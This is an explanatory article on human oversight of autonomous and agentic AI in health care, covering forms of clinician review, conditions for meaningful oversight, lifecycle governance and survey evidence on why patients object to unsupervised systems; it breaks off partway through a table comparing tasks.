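# Human oversight of autonomous and agentic AI in health care, and why patients object to unsupervised systems

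## What human oversight of health AI means

Human oversight of AI in health care means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. Hospitals, insurers and start-ups use AI to write up consultations, flag suspicious scans, answer patients' messages and prepare prescriptions, and nearly all promise that a human supervises it. In a recent American Medical Association study, two thirds of health care professionals reported using AI in their work, and many wanted more oversight of it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

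The law is one reason health AI comes with a promise of human oversight. In the United States, state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026), so a company whose software prescribes needs either a clinician's signature or an exemption. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health facilities, Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's law require a hospital to name qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to switch it off.

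The usual shorthand for human oversight is "human in the loop". A patient who hears the phrase learns that a person is involved at some point between the AI's output and its effect, but not at what point, what that person sees or what they can change. Much of that depends on what the AI does.

### Advice, single decisions and agents

Some AI only advises clinicians, so its output affects a patient only if a clinician acts on it. If a model wrongly suggests pneumonia after reading a chest X-ray, for example, the error can harm the patient only if a clinician follows the suggestion.

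Here, an AI system is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician approving that particular case, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The task can be very narrow. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app in Utah that examines a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

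An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as the health record, the telephone or a pharmacy network. Many agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Halamka and Cerrato, in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, say agents differ from these models because they act on the models' outputs. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent for patients on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The agent reads each new clotting test, compares it with the target range and looks for an explanation, such as a missed dose, a new medicine or a change of diet. It alerts staff immediately if the value is critical and on a schedule if it is borderline, but it may not change a dose without a human's consent.

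So a system can have autonomy without agency, or the reverse. The acne app can prescribe without anyone's approval, but it does only one task, in a fixed order. The warfarin agent does many tasks but must get approval before the most important one. Agents do make oversight harder in one respect, because their work can run for hours or days, as Dinc and Ardic point out. A clinician who checks only the end result may do so after several earlier steps have already taken effect.

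### Five forms of oversight, and one prescription

Repeat prescriptions are a good test case because they involve few steps. In the Utah renewal service described in Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), patients prove their identity and name the medicine. The software checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days if it finds no problems. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

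Suppose a 61-year-old man asks at nine on a Monday morning for another 90-day supply of lisinopril, a daily blood-pressure drug. Three weeks ago, a cardiologist at another hospital added spironolactone. Both drugs can raise blood potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a careful doctor would want a recent blood test before renewing. The software has no access to the other hospital's records, and the man, who feels well, answers that nothing has changed, so the software recommends renewal. If nobody objects, the pharmacy will have the tablets ready by noon and he will take the first on Tuesday.

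Live supervision involves the human most, because a clinician follows the exchange as it happens and can interrupt. She reads the man's answers as he types them and can ask what else he is taking, so she can stop the error before the software recommends anything. But this requires a clinician's full attention for every patient, so the software saves little of the labour it was meant to save.

Under approval before action, a clinician must accept each of the AI's outputs before it reaches the patient, the record or the pharmacy. When she does this after the AI's conversation with the patient has ended, it is called asynchronous review. In the man's case, she sees his answers, the old prescription and the recommendation, and the pharmacy dispenses no tablets until she accepts the recommendation. But the spironolactone is not in the file, so she will catch the error only if she thinks to telephone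 him or look for records from elsewhere.

With retrospective review of every case, the prescription goes out at 9:05 on Monday, and a clinician reads all the week's renewals on Friday afternoon. She sees the same file, but by then the man has taken four tablets. She can call him, order the blood test and tell him not to take the other 86. That may well be soon enough, depending on how fast his potassium is rising, which nobody has measured.

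Sampling review means checking only a fraction of cases after the fact. If the clinician reviews a random tenth of renewals at the end of each month, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will ever open this man's file, and if somebody does, he may already be weeks into the new supply. Sampling therefore gives him almost no protection. It is useful for estimating how often the software goes wrong, but it is imprecise for rare errors. If 20 of a month's 1,000 renewals have a hidden problem like his, a random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average, and about 12 per cent of the time it will contain none.

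The last form is review only on escalation, where a clinician sees a case only if a rule or the AI's own judgement hands it over, or if the patient asks. Escalation works for problems that the system can detect. A rule might, for example, send every patient with a high potassium result to a doctor. The system can't detect the problem in this case, because there is no potassium result and the software has no sign of a second drug. The man also sees no reason to ask for a human, so no clinician looks at the request. The error then stops only if a pharmacist happens to have the spironolactone on file or if the man falls ill.

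In practice, services combine these forms, such as sampling and escalation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, proposes matching the form of oversight to the risk: an audit after the fact may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need control points before the AI's output takes effect.

### Four conditions for a reviewer who can change the outcome

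The approving doctor in the example had full formal power to stop the prescription but would probably have let it through. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. They name four conditions for it. Duke Health's *Comment*, a summary from the programme that produced the commentary with the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC, lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, reports them in more technical terms as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

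The approving doctor had no way to know what the software had checked. Suppose her screen showed "no interactions found". She would take that to mean the man's medicines are safe together, when the software had only found no conflict among the medicines it could see. Her signature would still be genuine, and the hospital could show an auditor a physician's approval for every renewal. Training would help, but it takes time. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a commentary drawing on workshops and observation in hospitals, describes the demand for continuous "digital literacy" training as an undue strain on physicians who already have enough to do.

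A doctor with 240 renewals to review in a four-hour session has one minute for each. If checking the record properly takes three minutes, she needs twelve hours. She will skim, as anyone would, and skimming invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The log will still show 240 approvals. Yu's term "cognitive space" suggests that she also needs attention, which is harder to measure than time and which she may lack if she clears the queue between two emergencies.

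A reviewer can understand the system and have enough time, yet still lack the authority to change its decisions. For example, a nurse checking how an AI has sorted patients' messages might find one marked "routine, answer within three days" and think the patient needs a call today. The software might let her add a comment but allow only the medical director, who reads comments the next morning, to change the category. Or it might let her change the category herself but require a written justification only when she disagrees with the AI. Either way, the hospital can report that a nurse reviews every message. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that checkpoints of this kind can preserve compliance on paper while leaving the algorithm's influence much the same. It proposes specifying who reviews, when, with what information and with what power to override or reverse, and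 how the reviewer documents the review.

The ability to intervene depends on practical arrangements such as connected systems and available staff. In the weekly review, the doctor finds the potassium problem on Friday and presses "reject". The button marks the file as rejected but sends nothing to the pharmacy, and the patient's telephone number is in a different system. He takes his tablet on Saturday, even though she found the problem in time and had full authority to act. The same problem can affect a whole hospital. Management may be entitled to switch off the renewal software, but if it has reassigned the staff who used to handle renewals, nobody will do so, because there would be no one to process 1,000 requests a month. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, which gives a very similar list of conditions, adds that the clinician must be able to carry on safely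 when the system is unavailable.

The conditions apply to all five forms of oversight. The form determines when a human could step in, but whether she can do anything useful then depends on the conditions. A one-minute approval may catch fewer problems than a careful review three days later.

The four conditions are a reasoned proposal. Someone would have to measure whether hospitals that meet all four harm fewer patients than hospitals that meet two. Yu makes the same point about safeguards in general, arguing that what counts is whether they work in the circumstances where the patient needs them.

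### Oversight from procurement to decommissioning

Hardly any of the failures above were the reviewer's fault, and she could have fixed few of them on the day. Van de Sande and his co-authors address this with a framework that, according to Duke Health's summary, builds the four conditions into every stage of a system's life, from procurement and deployment through monitoring to decommissioning, so that safety does not depend on individuals staying vigilant.

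For the renewal software, this might mean that before signing the contract, the hospital asks which records the software can read and requires a working recall message to pharmacies, since the vendor has less reason to build one after the sale. At deployment, the hospital would name the reviewers, limit the number of renewals per session, and give each reviewer the right to refuse one without asking anybody. Once the software is running, someone other than the individual reviewer would track how often doctors reject its recommendations, for which drugs and for which patients. Before retiring the software, the hospital would decide who takes over the open requests and who keeps the records of past decisions, because patients will still be taking tablets that the software renewed.

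Monitoring may be the easiest stage for hospitals to skip, because nothing seems to have changed, but a system's performance can shift while its code stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes including new patient populations, new devices, altered coding systems and changes in data from other systems. A doctor who approves renewals one at a time cannot see this drift. The gastroenterology review therefore divides the duties. Developers define the intended use, document the limits and validate updates. Health care organisations handle purchasing, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incidents. Clinicians interpret the output for the patient in front of them.

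Others have less faith in clinician oversight. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that the human in the loop serves more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. They give three reasons. One, which is close to the four conditions, is that clinicians work under constraints that rule out serious questioning of an algorithm's output. The other two are that AI can amplify existing inequities on a very large scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. More time per case would do little about these two problems, because the pattern shows only across many cases. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants policymakers to reduce the clinician's role in overseeing AI, according to The Regulatory Review. The lifecycle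 framework takes a middle position, keeping the clinician in the loop but making the institution responsible for giving her a job she can do.

### "Autonomous" care in the brochure and in the clinic

Companies market much health AI as if it will soon not need this supervision. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) report in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* that start-ups building agentic AI for all industries raised $3.8 billion in 2024, nearly three times as much as in 2023. They cite articles from two large suppliers, GE HealthCare and athenahealth, as examples of marketing that presents agents as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning. They also asked people in the field what the systems do.

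Between August and December 2025, researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States by video, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They spoke to developers, people who integrate AI into clinical work, and users, including physicians, a nurse practitioner, a start-up's chief executive, several doctoral students and a research director in federal health IT. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight. One researcher in clinical AI called the systems "0% autonomous" and said "there's always a physician in the loop". An assistant for programming deep brain stimulators cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Agents had advanced furthest in note-taking, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval, where interviewees thought mistakes were less likely to hurt anyone. The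 start-up's chief executive still warned that writing unchecked notes straight into permanent records would lead to terrible mistakes once the numbers were large enough.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an agent is. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while clinical staff tended to mean automating a workflow with concrete steps. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword" for whatever current systems cannot yet do. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues warn that this ambiguity allows a vendor to sell a product as autonomous, then call it a mere tool when something goes wrong. They want regulators to make companies disclose the level of autonomy a system is designed for alongside the level they advertise.

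The study is good evidence of how informed insiders saw the field in late 2025, but weaker evidence for its broadest claim, that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings. Its twenty participants could report only on the systems they knew. Most worked in universities, technology companies or research institutions, so their accounts may not reflect community and rural hospitals. None took part as a patient. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts and did not observe the systems in use.

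The interviews also ended just before the clearest attempts to do without the physician. Utah's renewal service, run by Doctronic, started in January 2026 with doctors reviewing every order, and the company expects to fully automate refills soon, according to Perrone. The acne app followed in October. HealthDay reports that a physician approves prescriptions for the app's first 100 patients before they go out, and after that the app sends them on its own.

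## What patients object to, and why

A company that takes the physician out of a service, as the Utah acne app does after its first 100 patients, can expect objections, but patients may have different reasons for them. Proof that the software makes few mistakes may reassure a patient who fears errors, but it won't satisfy one who wants someone to talk to. Surveys give a fair idea of how many patients want a doctor in charge. Their reasons are harder to establish, and much of the evidence on them comes from experiments in which researchers change one feature of the care at a time.

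### How many want a doctor to decide

For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Staff handed out the questionnaire and displayed it in waiting rooms, and about half of the answers came from radiology departments. This was a convenience sample, so the percentages describe patients who were present and willing to fill in a form. Among the respondents, 72 per cent said they knew little or nothing about AI.

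Busch and colleagues asked patients who should make a diagnosis if an AI "has about the same accuracy as doctors". Of the 12,652 who answered, 72.9 per cent wanted AI and physicians to diagnose together, with physicians making the final decision. Another 13.6 per cent wanted the two to have equal authority. Only 4.4 per cent chose AI alone, and 6.6 per cent chose physicians without AI.

Patients may want a doctor involved because they want fewer mistakes, even though the question assumes that the AI and the doctor are equally accurate. Suppose each misses 10 cancers in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer only about once in 100. But this doesn't explain why patients cared who made the final decision. With equal accuracy, that should make little difference, yet 72.9 per cent gave the final decision to the physician and 2.5 per cent chose a joint diagnosis in which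 the AI decides. Unless many patients didn't believe the two were equally accurate, something other than accuracy influenced their choice.

The answers also depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In the same survey, 42.9 per cent agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, and about 30 per cent disagreed. That is roughly six times the share who wanted an AI to have the final say on a diagnosis. A patient can find a system good enough and still prefer a doctor when one is available. A vendor that asks patients whether they would accept an AI will therefore report far more support than a hospital that asks whether they would prefer an AI or a doctor.

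Over half of patients in very poor health had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with under 7 per cent of those in very good health. Only 199 patients in very poor health answered, and Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences with health care may explain part of the gap. Still, the patients who would encounter these systems most often viewed them least favourably. Patients in the Global South were more likely to choose diagnosis by AI alone (7.7 per cent) than those in the Global North (2.6 per cent).

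### What patients will trade for a clinician

Most people say they want a doctor when a questionnaire asks, because they give up nothing by saying so. A choice experiment makes people weigh trade-offs by choosing repeatedly between options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment conducted with 3,000 US adults between 11 December 2024 and 1 January 2025.

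Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, all at the same price, and picked one from each pair. The visits differed in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from, and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved or certified it. Each effect below is averaged over all the other features.

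| Change in the visit | Change in the probability of choosing it, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | +19.1 |
| Clinician present, instead of absent | +18.4 |
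| AI trained on data representative of the US population, instead of no information | +11.9 |
| FDA approval, instead of none | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification, instead of none | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification, instead of none | +7.8 |

The paper reports these effects as percentages and describes respondents as "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, as does the University of Michigan's press release on the study, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. But the figures are differences between probabilities, so they are percentage points. Respondents had to pick one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all the visits they saw. If half of the visits included a clinician, respondents chose about 59 per cent of those and 41 per cent of the others. The gap is 18 percentage points, but it means respondents were about 45 per cent more likely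 to choose a visit with a clinician. When only one of the two visits had a clinician, they chose it about 68 per cent of the time.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most to patients. This holds across the full range they tested, which includes an AI worse than a general practitioner that no hospital should use. If the AI already matches a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), less than the 18.4 points that having a clinician adds. On these averages, a clinic that made this improvement but removed its clinician would lose more patients than it gained. This assumes that a clinician adds the same number of points however well the AI performs, which Bracic and colleagues did not estimate.

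One of the paper's authors is W. Nicholson Price II, the law professor who wants policymakers to reduce the clinician's role in oversight. In the university's release, he warns health systems not to assume that clinicians will be available at each visit or have the time and skill to check AI. The experiment can't settle that dispute because it measured what attracts patients, not what protects them. The certification results show how much the two can differ. Respondents gave local review the least weight of the three kinds of certification, although Bracic and colleagues note that it can show that a system works in the place where the patient is being treated.

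It is also unclear what respondents valued about the clinician, because they were told only that one was present during the visit. Bracic and colleagues take this to stand for oversight, but a clinician in the room can also examine the rash, answer questions and reassure the patient.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the check itself. In the study, 340 US patients saw pairs of information labels for a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A line on provider oversight, meaning the patient's own health care provider had verified the result, raised the probability of accepting the device by 17.9 percentage points, the largest effect of the eight kinds of information tested. It raised the probability of trust by 15.5 points, less than regulatory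 approval (19.3) or high accuracy (16.6). The provider did not have to be in the room, so verification itself seems to matter to patients.

The effect of provider oversight varied widely between patients. It increased acceptance by 30 points among people aged 55 or over, but by only 13 to 14 among younger people. The increase was 25 points among those with little or moderate familiarity with AI and under 10 among the very familiar. The participants were volunteers from a research registry, and 78 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, so the average effect among ordinary patients may well differ. In a further test, where participants judged one label at a time, Zhu and colleagues found that information about oversight also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion, perhaps because they felt the oversight already provided one.

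### Fear of mistakes

If patients objected only because they expected AI to make more mistakes, better software would eventually end the objection. There is good evidence that mistakes matter a great deal. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 3,030 people in Germany to rate, on a seven-point scale, their support for a hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors. The short descriptions they read varied in how often the AI erred, whether it decided independently, what it cost and whether doctors could trace and monitor its work.

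For diagnosis, support was 0.78 points lower if the AI made mistakes more often than doctors, and 0.70 points higher if it made them less often, than if it made them equally often. Support was only 0.41 points lower for an AI that decided independently and told patients the result itself than for one that worked with doctors. Reliability explained up to 10.5 per cent of the variation in answers, while independence explained at most 1.3 per cent.

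Germans may have been fairly relaxed about an AI deciding as long as somebody was watching it, so these results don't support removing the doctor altogether once the software is good enough. Adding the effects together, an independent AI that errs less often than doctors gets 0.29 points more support than one that works with doctors and errs as often as they do. But in both cases doctors can trace the AI's work and monitor it constantly. If nobody can trace or monitor the independent AI, its support drops by 0.86 points, leaving it 0.57 points behind. Kühne and colleagues call this feature transparency, but the wording combines an explanation with human supervision.

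Their health results are also hard to reconcile with Busch's. Germans who thought their health was worse than average objected less to independent decisions, whereas the sickest hospital patients were the most negative about AI in general. This may be because the two teams measured different things. Someone who already dislikes medical AI has less support to withdraw when the AI also acts alone.

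Many patients would still choose a human doctor after being told that an AI is more accurate. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports a US experiment in which 52.9 per cent of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1 per cent an AI clinic. Some respondents read that, according to their own doctor, studies had proved the AI more accurate than even specialists. This multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 1.48. In a group where 47 per cent would otherwise choose the AI, that would raise the share to about 57 per cent, with more than four in ten still choosing the human doctor.

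*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* also found that patients preferred a human doctor even though they knew that AI could offer expert-level accuracy, and that they were least willing to choose a fully autonomous device. Because expert-level accuracy only matches a doctor's, these patients gave up no accuracy by choosing a doctor.

*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many patients do not expect AI to make more mistakes than doctors. The survey covered 162 outpatients at a London hospital network between September 2023 and January 2024. Asked whether AI would cause more or fewer errors than doctors, 29 per cent gave answers unfavourable to AI, 36 per cent gave favourable answers and 35 per cent were undecided. Yet 50 per cent distrusted a computer to make medical decisions, while 23 per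 cent trusted one, so at least some of those who distrusted it must have had a reason other than a higher error rate.

### Being treated as an average

One possible reason patients object is the worry that an AI is less able than a human to take account of what is individual about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls this uniqueness neglect. In a series of experiments, people were less likely to use care from an automated provider and would pay less for it. They also responded less to differences in performance between providers when the providers were automated.

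In support of their explanation, Longoni and colleagues found that resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when people chose for somebody else, and when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it. The result about choosing for others is the strongest support, because someone who merely thought AI was careless should want to protect other people from it too.

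Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) argue that the experiments show people weighing accuracy against their dislike of automation, though some readers have taken them to show that people reject medical AI however good it is. Participants preferred the human when the two had performed equally well, but preferred the AI when they knew it had outperformed the human. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agree that resistance is one consideration among several and say they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. So uniqueness neglect makes an AI less appealing, but a large enough advantage in accuracy can make up for it.

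Later studies with other designs only partly support the idea. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, a promise to listen to patients' preferences and goals raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by a factor of 1.27. But the promise was that clinic staff would listen, in a 45-minute interview, so it offered human contact as well as personal treatment. Kühne and colleagues asked how likely respondents thought it was that their diagnosis would be tailored to them. An AI deciding independently lowered this expectation by 0.35 points, but frequent errors lowered it by 0.74. Kühne and colleagues suspect that people form one general impression of a system and that it influences all their answers. If so, some of what looks like concern about individuality may be a general dislike of the system.

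The worry can also work in AI's favour. According to Bracic and colleagues, *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* (Frank, Elbæk and colleagues, 2021) found that patients were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they believed that clinicians would ignore their unique characteristics.

Whether better accuracy would remove this objection depends on which patients get the more accurate advice. Suppose an AI gives the right advice to 95 patients in 100 and a doctor to 90. Ten of the 100 take several medicines, and among those ten the AI is right for seven and the doctor for nine. The AI is better on average, but a patient with five prescriptions would be sensible to choose the doctor. Similarly, a low overall error rate for renewals would be a poor guide to the risk for the man with the undisclosed spironolactone, because his risk comes from a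 drug that the software has no record of.

A hospital could therefore answer part of the objection by publishing results for particular groups of patients, although how many patients would notice is uncertain. Bracic's respondents favoured an AI trained on representative data by 11.9 points over one they had no information about. But they treated an AI trained disproportionately on data from wealthy white men no differently from one they had no information about. Zhu's participants were more accepting of the device when they learned that researchers had tested it on outside patients as well as internally, but by less than 4 points, perhaps because few of them knew why outside testing matters.

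### Someone to talk to, and someone to answer for it

In the 43-country survey, 61.8 per cent of patients worried that AI would reduce contact between physicians and patients. In London, 93 per cent thought it important "to be treated as a person and not a number", and 80 per cent would not be satisfied with an AI decision that ignored their feelings. Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because few people would disagree with such statements. But patients say similar things when researchers let them raise their own concerns. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of 2,114 people with cancer. In seven of them, patients raised concerns about the quality of their care, such as shorter appointments, less communication and fewer chances to ask questions. A survey of patients in Tunisia, *Unlocking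 Patient Resistance to AI in Healthcare*, also linked a need for personal contact with resistance to AI.

More accurate diagnosis does not restore a lost conversation. It may even make the loss more likely, since a manager who trusts the software has less reason to pay for the appointment. But an AI can sometimes supply part of what patients miss. Hilbers and colleagues mention a study in which 17 patients with pancreatic cancer rated a chatbot's answers slightly higher for empathy than those of specialists. The study was small, and a kind answer on a screen does not tell patients that a person has taken an interest in them. Still, the result suggests that hospitals should ask patients what they want from contact before assuming that any human will do.

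Under asynchronous review, a doctor may check every patient's file without speaking to any of them. This may well reassure patients who fear mistakes, but it does nothing for those who wanted to talk to a doctor. A hospital that advertises "physician oversight" to those patients may disappoint them.

Patients also want to know who will answer for a mistake. In the London survey, 71 per cent thought doctors should be responsible when AI is used for medical decisions, and 9 per cent leaned the other way. A patient could accept an unsupervised decision and still expect a doctor to answer for it, so this result does not necessarily show the strong opposition to autonomous AI that Maclean and colleagues see in it. Their statistical analysis suggests that responsibility is a separate concern. Most of the 18 questions fell into groups about usefulness and safety, personal interaction, or comparison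 with doctors, but the responsibility question belonged to none of them. A patient's view of AI's safety therefore did little to predict whom that patient would hold responsible.

In a choice experiment by Ploug and colleagues, described by Kühne and colleagues, about 1,000 adults in Denmark chose between hospitals that used AI. The most important feature was whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment planning. This mattered more than whether the AI's decisions could be explained or whether it had been tested for discrimination. Four studies in the cancer review also reported worries about errors for which the AI would not be accountable.

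Greater accuracy makes this problem rarer but doesn't solve it. If a service renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000, 100 patients are harmed. If the error rate fell by 90%, ten patients would still be harmed, and each would want an explanation, treatment and perhaps compensation. They need a named person or organisation with a duty to respond, which the hospital can arrange whether or not a clinician approves each renewal.

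### Questioning the decision

A patient who disagrees with a doctor can mention that she has had the same rash every winter since childhood, and the doctor can look again. Patients seem to expect clinicians to keep this possible when AI is involved. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils from nine hospital sites in one US network. Participants wanted their clinician to act as a "bridge" who interprets what the AI produces, explains its role to them and makes the final decision. They also wanted rules for handling disagreements between an AI and a clinician.

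In a questionnaire before the interviews, council members rejected giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions, with an average score of 1.38 on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement. They agreed that AI has a role in health care, with an average of 4.29, and were close to neutral on a right to opt out. But 95 per cent were white, 81 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had volunteered to advise a hospital, so they were probably more used than most people to speaking up to doctors. The interviews also lasted only about 20 minutes. Their answers are useful for identifying why patients object, but are weak evidence of how common each reason is.

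Busch and colleagues asked patients to choose between an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not, and 70.2 per cent chose the explainable system. But the researchers did not tell them how much accuracy they would be giving up. Many patients who would sacrifice one correct diagnosis in 1,000 for an explanation might refuse to sacrifice one in ten.

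The patient with the rash also needs more than an explanation. An AI could tell her exactly which features of the photograph suggested scabies and still have no way to use what she says about her winters. Patients in her position need a way for new information to change the decision, either through a person or through software designed to accept it. A more accurate AI would give them fewer reasons to object, but they would still need a way to do so.

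Doctors' reasoning is less open to inspection than patients tend to think. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge conclude that people are reluctant to use medical AI because they find algorithms hard to understand and overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's decisions. The evidence comes from five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. Most people could say that a dermatologist recognises a cancerous mole from experience, but far fewer could say which features she weighs, or how much, which is roughly what they complain of not knowing about the AI.

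If part of the objection rests on an illusion, information might reduce it, and a poster by Cadario (2020) reports a test of this idea. Without an intervention, people's sense of understanding differed by 1.10 points on a seven-point scale between human and algorithmic decisions, and their intention to use them differed by 0.57. With an intervention, the gaps shrank to 0.08 and 0.01. However, this result concerns the feeling of understanding. A company could use a friendly diagram to make patients feel that they understand its software without making any decision easier to challenge.

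So a patient who says "I want to know how it decides" may be holding AI to a stricter standard than doctors, but that does not make the request unreasonable. Patients can at least ask a doctor a follow-up question, and the fact that they overestimate how much of the answer they understand is a reason for doctors to explain better too.

All of this evidence comes from fairly simple uses of AI. Busch, Bracic, Zhu, Kühne and their colleagues asked about a diagnosis, a treatment plan or an alert from a watch. None of them described an agent that telephones a patient, orders a test and moves an appointment based on the result. Patients would probably worry more about questioning such a system and about who answers for it, because there are more decisions to dispute and each depends on the last. But they might also welcome an agent that makes it easier to move an appointment. A hospital planning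 to use one should ask its own patients about the actual sequence of steps before relying on surveys about AI for rashes and X-rays.

### Less openness and plenty of use

People's use of AI fits poorly with all these reservations. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a poll of 1,007 US adults, conducted from 16 to 20 January 2026. Only 42 per cent were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024. The margin of error was 3.5 points, so the fall is probably real unless the 2024 sample was much smaller. Yet 51 per cent of the 2026 respondents had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.

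Some of the people who are sceptical of AI in their care use it themselves. Because 51 per cent of respondents had used AI in this way and only 42 per cent were open to it in their care, at least 9 per cent must have used it without being open to it in their care. The true share could be much larger.

Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall in openness to the hype cycle, in which disappointment follows early excitement. He expects openness to recover within two to five years. Disappointment may have contributed, since the share of people who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64 to 55 per cent. But people who are disappointed with a technology do not usually rely on it for important decisions, so the hype cycle explains only part of the result.

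A better explanation is that the two questions describe different situations. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee at eleven at night has chosen to use it. She can rephrase the question, ignore the answer or see a doctor in the morning, and she hasn't lost contact with a clinician, because none was available. When a clinic uses AI in her care, the clinic makes the choice, and she may not know what the software did or how to dispute it. Most of the objections described above apply much more strongly to the clinic's AI than to her chatbot.

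The phrase "important health decision" is also broad. In the same poll, 62 per cent used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, while 25 per cent used it to compare treatments or help make a treatment decision. Respondents might disagree about whether waiting another day to call the doctor is an important decision. A health system therefore can't use the 51 per cent figure to estimate how many patients would let software prescribe for them.

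Price and waiting time matter as well. Bracic's respondents were told that every visit cost the same, and were told nothing about waiting times. Under those conditions, they preferred the clinician by roughly two to one. A real patient might have to choose between an AI renewal today and an appointment in nine days with a $60 fee. Some of those who would choose the doctor on a questionnaire will take the AI renewal, either because they don't mind it or because they can't pay the fee or wait nine days. Uptake figures will look the same in both cases.

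A hospital could find out how many patients accept an AI renewal only to avoid a wait by comparing their choices with and without a delay. Suppose it offers 1,000 patients a renewal by AI or by a doctor, on the same day and at the same price, and 650 choose the doctor. It then offers another 1,000 the AI today or the doctor in nine days, and only 200 choose to wait. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 450 in every 1,000 patients accepted the AI because of the delay. A hospital that counted only the 800 AI renewals would mistake those 450 for satisfied customers.

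## Deciding which tasks may run without a clinician's approval

Most patients would probably let software move an appointment, but few would let it choose their chemotherapy. A hospital has to decide which tasks between these two need a clinician's approval, using criteria that will also apply to the next product. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be excellent for one task and unacceptable for another, depending on what happens to the patient after an error.

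### Six questions about the task

The table applies six questions to four tasks, assuming each time that the software's output takes effect without a clinician's approval.

| | Booking an appointment | Renewing a blood-pressure drug | Signing off a chest X-ray as normal | Choosing a new cancer treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How bad is an error? | Usually a wasted trip | Usually minor, occasionally dangerous | A missed tumour or infection | Possibly fatal |
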